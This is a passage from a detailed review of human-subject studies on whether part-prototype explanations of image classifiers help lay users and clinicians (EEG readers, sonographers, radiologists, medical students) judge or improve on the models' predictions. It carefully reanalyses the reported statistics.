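| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.5 |
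| GradCAM with three example photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 0.6 |
| BagNet with three example photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 0.8 |

With 50 people per study, each estimate is uncertain by 0.3 or 0.4 either way. ProtoPNet's estimate is therefore probably above zero, but ProtoTree's and plain GradCAM's may not be, and the order of the others could easily change if the studies were repeated.

Averaging across participants also makes them look slightly worse than they are. Suppose a trusting person believes 84 percent of right predictions and 50 percent of wrong ones, while a sceptic believes 50 and 16 percent. Each has a $d'$ of 1, but their averages, 67 and 33 percent, give only 0.88. Participants did vary this much. On ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, individual scores had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce about 22 with five questions each, so some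 people evidently believed nearly everything and others very little.

Participants' overall scores on ProtoTree's ten questions also varied about as much as they would if everyone had tossed a coin for each answer. The standard deviation was 15.2 percentage points, and coin tossing would give 15.8. The paper's two percentages for ProtoTree imply an overall score of 51.6 percent, but its text gives 53.6. The higher figure would raise $d'$ to about 0.2, which is still very low.

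The last two rows of the table show that once the heatmap groups also had training photographs, both did at least as well as the ProtoPNet group, so the part-by-part matching may have added little. The heatmap groups improved mainly by believing more of the right predictions, and their belief in wrong ones fell by only 2 to 4 points.

### When most predictions are right

Half of the predictions in the agreement task were wrong, but this ProtoPNet is wrong only about 20 percent of the time. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. Suppose a user sees 1,000 predictions, of which 800 are right, and believes them at the rates that Kim and colleagues measured.

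| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| User believes | 586 | 107 |
| User doubts | 214 | 93 |

The user correctly believes 586 predictions and correctly doubts 93, so 68 percent of their judgements are correct. Someone who ignored the explanations and believed every prediction would be correct in 80 percent of cases. The user does worse because they catch 93 mistakes but also doubt 214 correct predictions.

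People who knew the model's accuracy would presumably doubt it less often, but the explanations wouldn't help them much. At a $d'$ of 0.5, the best strategy under the standard assumptions is to believe almost every prediction, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point better than believing all of them. The explanations would be more useful for deciding which predictions to check by other means. In this example, 30 percent of the predictions the user doubts are wrong, compared with 15 percent of those the user believes.

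### Whether explanations cause the belief

Kim and colleagues describe these results as confirmation bias. Participants accepted 63 percent of ProtoPNet's predictions overall, although only half were right.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who assumes the model is right 80 percent of the time should believe more than 63 percent of its predictions. By that standard, participants were too sceptical of the right answers, and they also could not pick out the wrong ones.

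The studies also can't show that the explanations caused people to believe the predictions, because no group judged predictions without explanations. People might believe 60 percent of any computer's answers. The type of explanation does seem to matter somewhat, since belief in wrong predictions ranged from 54 percent with ProtoPNet to 67 percent with GradCAM. But ProtoPNet's explanations could have made people either more or less credulous than seeing no explanation.

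A similar comparison exists for concept bottleneck models, which explain a prediction through named attributes, such as the colour of a wing, and sometimes let the user interact with them. In the second experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants with interactive concepts resisted the model's errors better. They also became more confident in their own classifications, and their trust in the model may have fallen slightly. However, 30 of the 86 people who could interact with the concepts never did. The result suggests that explanations don't inevitably make people believe mistakes, but it doesn't directly apply to prototypes, which have no names and normally can't be changed by users.

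### Picking one bird out of four

In the distinction task, where people chose among four candidate species, guessing would give 25 percent.

| Explanation | Correct class chosen when the model was right | Correct class chosen when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | Not tested |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | Not tested |

Participants did better than guessing with all four methods on photographs that the model had classified correctly, but only slightly better with ProtoTree. ProtoTree's participants made two yes-or-no decisions and scored 33.8 percent. If they were equally good at both decisions, they got each one right about 58 percent of the time.

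When the model was wrong, participants who saw GradCAM heatmaps chose the correct species no more often than they would by guessing. But the same participants identified the species the model had predicted 53.6 percent of the time when Kim and colleagues asked them to. The heatmaps helped participants identify the model's prediction but not judge whether it was right. When the model is right, participants can choose the correct species just by identifying its prediction, so success on those photographs doesn't show that they can tell right predictions from wrong ones.

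ProtoPNet's 54.5 percent could have the same explanation, because its participants saw only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

GradCAM's lead over ProtoPNet is also less impressive than it looks. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the researchers scaled each set of four GradCAM heatmaps together, which preserved the differences in intensity between classes. Participants could therefore see roughly how strongly the model responded to each candidate class. Those shown ProtoPNet's explanations could not, because the researchers had removed its scores. GradCAM did poorly in the agreement task, where each heatmap was scaled separately.

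### How well participants thought they understood

Participants rated their understanding of the method after the introduction, after the task and after learning their score. A rating of 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". Across all 19 studies, the averages were 3.7, 3.8 and 3.5.

| Study | After introduction | After task | After seeing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, agreement | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
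| ProtoPNet, distinction | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| ProtoTree, agreement | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| ProtoTree, distinction | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

People who had just finished the ProtoTree agreement task rated their understanding at 3.7, close to "good", although their accuracy was barely above chance. Their ratings fell only after they saw their results. One participant in the studies wrote, "I thought I would do a bit better!" Several others made similar comments, and nobody reported doing better than expected.

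Some participants may have understood the method well. A person can know that the model compares parts of birds and still not be able to tell whether a particular comparison is sound, as ProtoTree's participants showed when they handled a simple decision tree without much trouble. A feeling of understanding is no evidence that someone can spot errors, which is a problem for any study that only asks people whether an explanation is clear.

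Participants also said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for a grocery checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. The ProtoPNet agreement group wanted 5.8, 7.8 and 9.4 points, and the corresponding ProtoTree group wanted 3.8, 4.2 and 5.1.

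Kim and colleagues interpret these figures as the accuracy that people would give up for interpretability. That probably overstates how much people valued the explanations, at least in the high-risk case, where several participants wrote that they wanted a more accurate model because more was at stake. The model's starting accuracy also matters. The largest increases people asked for, over 17 points, came from those who had used BagNet on ImageNet, where it was only 66.7 percent accurate and had plenty of room to improve.

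Opinions also varied widely. One participant wanted to be able to question a model that made high-stakes decisions, while another wrote, "I don't need to know how it works." Some participants sensibly valued explanations as a way to check the model's work, but their own results suggest that they would have had trouble checking it.

### Objections to the design

Davoodi and colleagues raised several objections to *HIVE* when they introduced their own experiments in 2023. These objections matter much more for some of *HIVE*'s results than for others.

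Their objection to rating scales is serious for the similarity ratings and the self-ratings of understanding, but it hardly affects the main results. In the agreement task, "somewhat confident" and "confident" count the same, so participants only have to decide whether they think a prediction is right or wrong. The scale has no neutral option, though, so some of the beliefs in the table may be weak. In the distinction task, participants choose an answer and use a scale only for the similarity ratings they give along the way.

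The complaint about hidden activation values is stronger. A real ProtoPNet displays its similarity scores, and a user who sees a low total might realize that none of the prototypes fits well. Participants in the agreement task didn't see these scores, so people might catch more of ProtoPNet's mistakes with the full display.

In the distinction task, restoring the numbers would raise the score but make it less informative, because people could just choose the highest total. They would then be right on nearly every photograph that the model had classified correctly and on almost none of the others. The prediction experiment by Davoodi and colleagues doesn't show whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones either, because they never asked people whether the model's answer was right.

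They also object that Kim and colleagues sorted the prototypes by class, whereas the model compares the image with all of them at once. This seems a minor problem for ProtoPNet, because each prototype belongs to one class, so four groups of prototypes fairly represent the four class scores. The objection applies more strongly to the agreement task, which shows only the predicted class. A user who sees that the bird's head matches one sparrow species fairly well can't tell whether another species matches better.

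Another criticism is that the default rectangles may have made some wrong predictions look more convincing than accurate outlines would have. Davoodi and colleagues also note that the participants didn't know the differences between 200 bird species. That limits what we can conclude about birders, but it isn't a flaw in a test of whether explanations help people who lack this knowledge.

None of this explains ProtoTree's poor results. Davoodi and colleagues accept both tasks as adequate for ProtoTree, and its results were the worst of the four methods on the distinction task and no better than guessing on the agreement task. ProtoPNet's results are more open to question. A version of the agreement task that included ProtoPNet's scores and its strongest rival class could settle much of the dispute.

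### Later attempts

Two later studies, *InfoDisent* (September 2024) and *EPIC* (May 2025), repeated the agreement task with newer methods. Each recruited 60 people per dataset on Clickworker. EPIC rearranges a trained network's internal channels without changing its predictions. Both methods build on an existing network, so neither is strictly a part-prototype model, but both show users a photograph next to patches from training images, as ProtoPNet does.

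Participants in the *EPIC* study chose from four answers much like those in *HIVE*. For wrong predictions, the percentages below are the published scores subtracted from 100%, so they show how often people believed those predictions. The $d'$ values are again rough estimates from group averages.

| Method and images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
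| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 57.3% | 0.7 |
| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.3 |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 0.4 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.2 |

With EPIC's explanations of birds, people believed wrong predictions more often than right ones. If the test contained equal numbers of each, participants judged only 45 percent correctly, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The *EPIC* paper says that users struggled to identify incorrect predictions and that this fits earlier findings. This understates the bird result, since even ProtoTree's users did not believe wrong predictions more often than right ones.

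The reversal might not appear again if the study were repeated. EPIC's reported statistics are consistent with about 600 answers per dataset in each study. If those answers were split evenly between right and wrong predictions, the 9.5-point gap would be uncertain by about 7.5 points either way, and by more if answers from the same person tended to agree. The data do fairly clearly rule out the possibility that EPIC's explanations made people good at spotting misclassified birds.

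The way *EPIC* displays its explanations may have contributed to this result. It selects the channels that contributed most to the predicted class and discards negative evidence, so the user sees only reasons in favour of the answer. Five plausible reasons can make a wrong answer look convincing. But this can't fully explain the result, because InfoDisent's explanations also emphasise the most important channels, and its users did considerably better with birds.

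The published figures could slightly overstate people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. To exclude careless workers, the researchers rejected anyone who gave the same answer to every question. This filter would also have removed anyone who was fully confident in every prediction, the most extreme form of the problem the study was meant to measure.

The second *EPIC* study asked people which of the model's two strongest classes it had chosen. They were right 56.8 percent of the time on ImageNet and 55.0 percent on birds, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both results are statistically significant, but if people knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 14 percent of the answers on ImageNet and 10 percent on birds. *InfoDisent* had reported better scores on both datasets. *EPIC* concludes that the method improves users' understanding beyond chance. The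 second study supports this, but the improvement is small and doesn't extend to recognising the model's mistakes.

Studies of newer part-prototype models have not tested whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones. *LucidPPN* included no wrong predictions, and participants in *DisParQ* and *ProDG* never judged whether a prediction was right. PIP-Net, LucidPPN and DisParQ may well give people better clues to a mistake than ProtoPNet did, but none of these studies tested that.

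## Whether clinicians decide better with prototypes

The lay users in *HIVE* knew little about birds that could help them judge a model's answer. Clinicians can draw on their own training, so they might use a prototype to check whether the model's reasons fit what they see in a scan.

Two reader studies give the most detailed evidence on whether prototypes help clinicians make better decisions. In one, accuracy rose sharply, but participants saw the model's prediction and the prototype together. In the other, participants saw the prediction first and the prototypes later, and the prototypes added little on average.

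### Brain recordings with and without AI

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use it to watch for seizures. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested ProtoPMed-EEG, a model that sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. People find these patterns hard to tell apart. Any two of the specialists and trained annotators who labeled recordings for the model agreed only 52 percent of the time on average.

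Each of ProtoPMed-EEG's 45 prototypes is a whole recording, so it is not strictly a part-prototype model. Thirty each represent a single class, and the other 15 represent recordings that fall between two classes. The model computes its class scores much as ProtoPNet does, but it doesn't mark the part of the recording that produced the similarity. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians must infer how much features such as the height and spacing of the peaks matter.

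Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician, and doctors from fields such as neurology and dermatology. None was an EEG expert. After basic training, they classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. The researchers randomly assigned them to start with or without AI and changed the order of the recordings between sessions. Their average accuracy was 47 percent without AI and 71 percent with it.

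The 2022 preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, lists each person's scores, which give these averages:

| Order | People | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI first | 5 | 45.6% | 72.6% |
| With AI first | 3 | 49.3% | 69.3% |

Practice explains little of the gain. In each condition, people in their second session scored only 3 to 4 points higher than people in their first. All eight people did better with AI, by 11 to 39 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the average gain is about 16 to 32 points. The paper's claim that every user improved significantly depends on a one-sided test. For the person with the smallest gain, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

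The aid as a whole helped these users, who recognised 45 percent of seizures without AI and 65 percent with it. They still missed about a third of seizures when they used the aid.

### What the EEG users saw

With AI, users saw the recording next to one prototype, a sentence naming the prototype's class, and a bar chart of the model's predictions for all six classes. Without AI, they saw only the recording. No group saw the recording with only the chart, so the study can't show how much, if any, of the 24-point gain came from the prototype.

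The users' behaviour gives only weak evidence of how they used the AI. They took an average of 32 seconds per recording with AI and 25 without, so they probably didn't just copy the chart every time, though some of the extra time may have gone to reading it. In the survey afterwards, one user wrote that it was useful to have the probabilities. Another thought the AI was worst at finding comparable recordings, which is a complaint about the prototypes.

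All seven people who answered the survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the session with AI. If they had, those who had AI first should have done better than the others when working without it. They scored 49.3 percent and the others 45.6 percent, but one group had three people and the other five, so the difference could easily be chance.

The choice of recordings also limits the result. Barnett and colleagues picked recordings on which the expert annotators largely agreed, which gave them reliable correct answers. These were probably easier for the model than typical recordings, so users probably saw fewer wrong predictions than they would in practice. The test also contained few recordings on which experts disagreed, which are the ones that prototypes between two classes are meant for.

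### The same ultrasound images three times

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) separated the model's prediction from its prototypes. The model, an adapted ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, estimates gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. Its classes are 13 age ranges covering weeks 13 to 42, most of them about two weeks long.

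Heads of similar ages look alike, so the researchers let each prototype count towards several age ranges. They also removed small weights, which left 34 of the original 65 prototypes. They showed clinicians the four prototypes that contributed most to each prediction. According to the supplement to *The Human Factor in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, these four accounted for 78.5 percent of the predicted class's score on average. Without this removal, the top four would have accounted for 43.1 percent.

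The participants were nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one doctor training in obstetrics, all working in the UK. Each estimated the age in the same 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. In stage 1 they saw only the image. Stage 2 added the model's estimate, and stage 3 added the prototypes, the matching regions and heatmaps of the similarity.

| | Stage 1: image only | Stage 2: with the model's estimate | Stage 3: with the estimate and prototypes |
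|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates reduced the average error by 7.8 days, which was statistically significant (p = 0.008). When prototypes were added, the error fell by another 1.4 days, which was not significant (p = 0.6). About 85 percent of the total 9.2-day reduction therefore came before participants saw any prototypes.

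The model's own average error on these images was 9.4 days. A clinician who copied its estimates would therefore have had a lower average error than the group did at every stage, even when the group saw the prototypes.

### How far the clinicians followed the model

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards a model's estimate after seeing it. If $p_1$ is the clinician's estimate from the image alone, $p_2$ is the estimate after seeing the advice and $m$ is the model's estimate, then

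$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1-m}$$

A value of 0 means the clinician kept their first estimate, 1 means they adopted the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means they moved past it. Nicolson and colleagues left out images where the clinician's first estimate was within a week of the model's, because the two already agreed.

Suppose a clinician first estimates an age of 190 days, sees that the model estimates 206 and changes the estimate to 202. The weight of advice is (190 − 202) / (190 − 206), or 0.75. This doesn't show whether the change made the estimate more accurate, because the formula doesn't include the true age.

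For that, Nicolson and colleagues defined appropriate reliance. If $y$ is the true age, they compute two values, each of which is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$R = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |p_2-m| < |p_1-m| \qquad\qquad E = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |m-y| < |p_1-y|$$

$R$ records whether the clinician's estimate moved closer to the model's, and $E$ records whether the model was more accurate than the clinician's first estimate. Reliance is appropriate when $R = E$. Under-reliance means not moving closer to a model that was more accurate, and over-reliance means moving closer to one that wasn't.

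Suppose the true age in the example is 210 days. The clinician's first estimate was 20 days off and the model's was 4 days off, so moving towards the model was appropriate. If the true age were 186 days, the errors would be reversed and the same move would be over-reliance, but the weight of advice would still be 0.75.

The definition is based on the clinician's decision to change their estimate, regardless of how accurate the new estimate is. For example, if the true age were 200 days and the clinician changed their estimate from 190 to 212 after seeing the model's estimate of 206, the reliance would count as appropriate even though the error had grown from 10 days to 12. The smallest change towards the model's estimate also counts as much as adopting it.

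Showing clinicians the prototypes did not significantly change any measure of reliance. In stage 3, clinicians ignored a better estimate from the model (under-reliance) about twice as often as they followed a worse one (over-reliance). Their score of 69.2 percent for appropriate reliance is hard to interpret without knowing the score of someone who always moved towards the model's estimate. On a task where the model is usually more accurate, that person might well have scored higher without judging any of the estimates.

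### What the prototypes added for each person

Clinicians differed widely, which the averages don't show. Nicolson and colleagues list each participant's change in average error from stage 2 to stage 3, along with their answer when asked how the explanations influenced their decisions. A negative change is an improvement. The answers are paraphrased here.

| Participant | Change in error (days) | Comment on the explanations |
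|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | Showed where the model was looking, which improved trust and understanding |
| 1 | −7.1 | Suggested where to look, but were sometimes completely off |
| 2 | −5.9 | Would give more confidence when scanning live |
| 3 | −2.8 | Had little influence, and some came from pregnancies of a completely different age |
| 4 | −1.1 | Helped with the estimates |
| 5 | −0.2 | Were very confusing, with boxes that often bore no relation to the image |
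| 6 | +0.4 | Were not particularly useful, since proven accuracy would be enough |
| 7 | +1.2 | Made no clear sense, so relied on own skill |
| 8 | +4.4 | Caused a loss of interest in the model's opinion |
| 9 | +4.6 | Were interesting as a view of how the AI reached its estimate |

Six people improved and four got worse. The paper tests the difference between the stages as if two separate groups of ten had taken part, so the large differences in skill between clinicians count as noise. Because the same people took part in both stages, a paired analysis of their individual changes is more precise. The changes average −1.36 days with a standard deviation of 4.33, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

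$$-1.36 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{4.33}{\sqrt{10}} \approx -1.36 \pm 3.09$$

or about −4.5 to +1.7 days. Treating the stages as separate groups would give a much wider interval, from about −6.6 to +3.8.

Even the paired result isn't significant, but the prototypes may still have had an effect. The study doesn't rule out a reduction of 4.5 days, which would be more than half as large as the gain from the model's estimates, or an increase of 1.7 days, which would be a small harm.

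*Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, a 2022 pilot, found that one clinician's error fell from 23.3 to 9.2 days with predictions and by another 0.8 days with explanations. The team originally planned to recruit 30 sonographers for the full study, more than took part. With 30 people and the same spread of changes, the confidence interval would have been about 1.6 days either way, so an average gain of 1.4 days would still not have been significant. A study would need about 80 clinicians to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

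### Why some clinicians improved and others got worse

Some of the changes in accuracy seem to come from following the model more or less often. Participant 0's estimates fell within the model's age range for 49 percent of images in stage 2 and 98 percent in stage 3, and their error dropped by 7.1 days. Participant 8's share fell from 97 to 69 percent, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Participants 4 and 6 agreed with the model on every image in both stages, and their errors hardly changed.

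Participant 8 also reported not revealing the model's predictions in stage 3, so the software apparently let people leave them hidden. For this person, the last stage did not simply add prototypes to the prediction.

Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, a prototype could improve their estimates just by persuading them to follow the model. That is a real benefit, but clinicians could get it without being able to tell good estimates from bad ones. Following the model can't explain all of the improvement, however, because Participant 1 also improved by 7.1 days while agreement with the model rose only from 29 to 37 percent.

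People who had done badly in stage 2 also had more room to improve. The published averages and individual changes imply a correlation of about −0.8 between a person's error in stage 2 and the change that followed. Seeing the prototypes may have persuaded clinicians who had been ignoring the model to rely on it, but seeing its estimates again might have been enough.

Nicolson and colleagues emphasise a different correlation. The more strongly participants agreed that the explanations had helped them make their estimates, the more their error fell (r = −0.74, p = 0.014). The researchers take this as a sign that participants knew when the explanations were helping.

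The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With ten people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.93 to −0.21. The supplement lists 47 factors that the researchers tested the same way, including age, experience and opinions about AI. Three had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce two or three among 47 unrelated factors. All three concerned opinions of the explanations, which makes a real connection more plausible, but the finding needs to be repeated with other clinicians.

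Even if the correlation is real, it wouldn't help a hospital decide in advance who should see prototypes. Participants gave these opinions after stage 3, and nothing the researchers had asked before then significantly predicted who would benefit.

### Confidence and trust

Clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates at each stage. The increase after the prototypes appeared was 0.06 points on a five-point scale, which the paper reports as significant (p = 0.014). This p-value is probably too small, because the analysis must have treated ratings of individual images as independent, although each person gave 65 of them. If it had treated the ten people as the independent units, the test couldn't have given a p-value below about 0.002, but the paper reports one far below 0.001 for the increase from stage 1 to stage 2. Some increase in confidence would also be natural on seeing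 the same images for the third time.

Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant, but the researchers had expected explanations to increase trust.

According to the supplement, four participants found the explanations helpful and six did not. The six rated the accuracy of the model's estimates at 4.17 out of 5 after stage 2 but 2.83 after stage 3, even though the estimates were the same. The other four raised their rating slightly, from 3.25 to 3.50. An unconvincing prototype may therefore make people doubt an accurate prediction.

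The ratings measured trust in the model as a whole, so they don't show whether people lost trust mainly in its wrong predictions. Losing trust in those could be useful, but following the model was usually the better choice. For clinicians in this position, a confusing explanation can therefore be worse than no explanation.

Some of the confusion probably came from the model's design. The researchers had deliberately let prototypes count towards several age ranges, and Participant 3 couldn't understand why some explanations related to a completely different gestational age. ProtoPool's shared prototypes had caused similar trouble for the online workers who tried to predict its decisions. The trained sonographers also noticed the familiar problem of matches that don't look alike. Participant 5 complained that the box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, and that the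 test image didn't show the head in the same position.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the format didn't suit the way clinicians think. Sonographers are used to measurements and anatomical landmarks, and no participant reported having used heatmaps to analyse images before. They propose training people to use the explanations or linking the explanations to diagnostic guidelines. They tested neither, so it's unclear whether better instructions or better prototypes would have helped.

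### The fixed order and the unusual task

All participants went through the stages in the same order, so any change in stage 3 could also come from practice, fatigue or remembering the images. They had seen the model's estimate for every image at least a day earlier. Some may have accepted it only on seeing it again, and others may have lost patience with a third round of the same 65 images.

Having a random half of the participants do stage 3 before stage 2 would help, but they might carry what they learned from the prototypes into stage 2. A cleaner control would be a separate group that repeated stage 2 instead of going on to stage 3. If that group's error also fell by 1.4 days, the prototypes would have added nothing on average. If its error rose by a day because participants were tired, the prototypes would have reduced error by more than 1.4 days.

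The task was also unusual. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by taking measurements such as head circumference and comparing them with a growth chart. In the study they had to judge the age by eye. Nicolson and colleagues say that nobody is an expert at this, although sonographers are best qualified to try.

This gave the model a large advantage. Clinicians reading images the way they were trained to might be about as accurate as the model, and they would then have more to gain from knowing when to overrule it. They might also be better at spotting a bad match. The study can't show whether prototypes would help in that situation. It also tested only people's first experience with prototypes, and clinicians who used the model for months might learn which ones to ignore.

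### Radiologists and wrong predictions

A smaller study separated cases the model got right from those it got wrong. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists to judge how likely lung nodules were to be cancerous. Five of them classified such nodules every day. The model, Proto-Caps, scores a nodule on attributes that radiologists use, such as roundness or edge sharpness, then shows a nodule from the training data as a prototype for each attribute.

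Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, each of these shows a whole nodule instead of a marked part. Each also represents a named attribute, so the radiologist doesn't have to guess what it stands for. The model can link prototypes to attributes because radiologists had labelled the attributes in its training data.

The questionnaire contained 36 nodules. The radiologists saw only the model's prediction for 12 of them, the prediction and attribute scores for another 12, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the last 12. The model's prediction was correct for half of the nodules in each set.

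The radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they were least accurate with the full explanation, and attribute scores alone made little difference. They also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions that came with explanations. The later paper *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) calls the explanations "persuasive".

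The study is too small to show how large these effects are. Each average for the model's right or wrong predictions comes from 36 answers, with six radiologists each judging six nodules. If about 70 percent of those answers were correct, the average would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Each version also used different nodules, so the ones shown with prototypes may have been unusually easy when the model was right and unusually hard when it was wrong. The 2025 paper describes the study as if every nodule had appeared in all three versions, but the original account divides the nodules between them.

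The display was also unfamiliar. Radiologists normally scroll through a three-dimensional scan and adjust the contrast, but in this study they saw a single slice and did not have the patient's history. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this may have made them less confident and easier to influence.

Half of the predictions in the questionnaire were wrong, whereas Proto-Caps is about 93 percent accurate if a rating within one point of the correct one on a five-point scale counts as right. Suppose prototypes made radiologists 5 percentage points more accurate when the model was right and 20 percentage points less accurate when it was wrong. In 1,000 cases, radiologists would get about 47 more right among the 930 correct predictions and 14 fewer right among the 70 wrong ones. Their overall accuracy would improve, but they would be worse at catching the model's mistakes.

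Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on why the hospital wants a radiologist to review the predictions. If the main purpose is to catch errors, a persuasive explanation works against it. Gallée and colleagues (2025) recommend using Proto-Caps mainly during development and testing. In clinical practice, they would have it intervene only when its prediction suggests that a radiologist has missed a cancer.

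Five of the six radiologists thought that the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, but only three thought the prototypes did. Four said that the prototypes made their work easier, and three said the scores did. One commented that the examples could draw attention to parts of a nodule that a radiologist had overlooked at first.

### Reader studies since 2025

Among the reader studies of part-prototype models published in 2025 and 2026, only Nicolson and colleagues' study appears to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. In two projects from 2025, *Human-aligned Deep Learning* and *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, radiologists rated ProtoPNet's explanations of breast images, but such ratings don't show whether prototypes improve diagnoses.

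A 2026 study used a similar three-stage design to test heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists read images unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers secretly changed 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them plausible but wrong. A study of prototypes could alter predictions in the same way to collect enough wrong ones, and the longer gap would make it harder for clinicians to remember their earlier answers.

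## What expertise changes

The clinicians in the reader studies all had medical training, but neither the EEG users nor the sonographers had much practice at the exact task. So whether experts benefit from prototypes depends on what they are expert in.

### Three kinds of expertise

Subject expertise, meaning knowledge of the things in the images, could help a person tell whether a matched part matters. A marsh wren has a white eyebrow and a house wren doesn't, so a birder would look for the eyebrow and give less weight to a match between two brown wings. A lay user might only notice that the wings look alike.

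Some mistakes are very hard to catch without expert knowledge. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that its participants confused most often. With one type of classifier, 21 users accepted the prediction "western gull" for a California gull, and 12 accepted "American crow" for a fish crow.

Task expertise is practice at making a particular judgement from a particular kind of picture. It gives people a sense of how much variation is normal and how often they are right. They need this sense to judge when to overrule a model. Task expertise can be narrow. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) cites an experiment in which fingerprint experts beat novices at matching fingerprints but did no better with upside-down faces.

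People with machine-learning expertise know how the model produces its answer and its explanation. For example, they know that ProtoPNet returns a best match even when nothing in the photograph resembles the prototype, and that a box may leave out much of what the score depends on. This could make them more sceptical of a neat explanation, but it wouldn't help them tell one wren species from another.

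### Trained readers judge the prototypes

The six radiologists in the 2024 study by Gallée and colleagues were least accurate on wrong predictions when they could see the prototypes. Four of them were senior radiologists with more than nine years of experience, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), which introduced the lung-nodule model Proto-Caps, had argued from sample cases that its prototypes could help people detect false classifications, which radiologists should be best able to do.

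Fuller explanations tended to raise the radiologists' confidence only when the model was wrong. When the model was right, the radiologists were "rather confident" on average, with or without an explanation.

Afterwards, the radiologists described the explanations as a second opinion that could confirm their own view or prompt them to reconsider it. But Proto-Caps computes its prediction from the prototypes it displays, so a radiologist who treats the prediction and the prototypes as two opinions counts the same evidence twice.

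In *ProtoSSL* (May 2026), Song, Sethi and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether people with medical training find the prototypes convincing. Their model classifies electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Each prototype comes from a one-second window of a real recording, so the model works much like a part-prototype model for images. It first learns 1,000 patterns from recordings without diagnoses, then assigns 14 of them to each diagnosis based on how selectively they respond to it. The comparison model learned its prototypes from recordings labelled with diagnoses.

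Seven final-year medical students with formal training in reading ECGs judged 20 cases covering four diagnoses, including premature heartbeats and a type of heart attack. The blinded study adapted its questions from Davoodi and colleagues. The students said whether each prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the new recording.

| Rated "good" | ProtoSSL | Model trained on diagnoses | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
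|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Matches | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 points (5.0 to 25.0) |

Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156. This is the lowest value the test can give with seven people ($2/2^7$), and it occurs only when everyone's difference points the same way. So all seven students favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. However, they saw only 20 cases, and another 20 might have produced a smaller gap.

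The students, who were trained to read such recordings, found ProtoSSL's prototypes more typical than the comparison model's, although ProtoSSL was slightly less accurate. It scored 0.881, and the comparison model scored 0.900. Song and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a recording with a diagnosis above one without it, averaged over the diagnoses.

The students accepted far more matches than the online workers in Davoodi and colleagues' study, who accepted at most 43 percent from any model. No lay users judged the same ECGs, so it is unclear whether the students' medical training explains the difference. Song and colleagues also used only cases that both models had classified correctly, so the prototype and the new recording always shared a diagnosis. A student who recognised that diagnosis in both could call the match convincing without comparing the waveforms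 closely. The students didn't use the model to make diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the prototypes would have improved their decisions.

### Birders with correct and incorrect explanations

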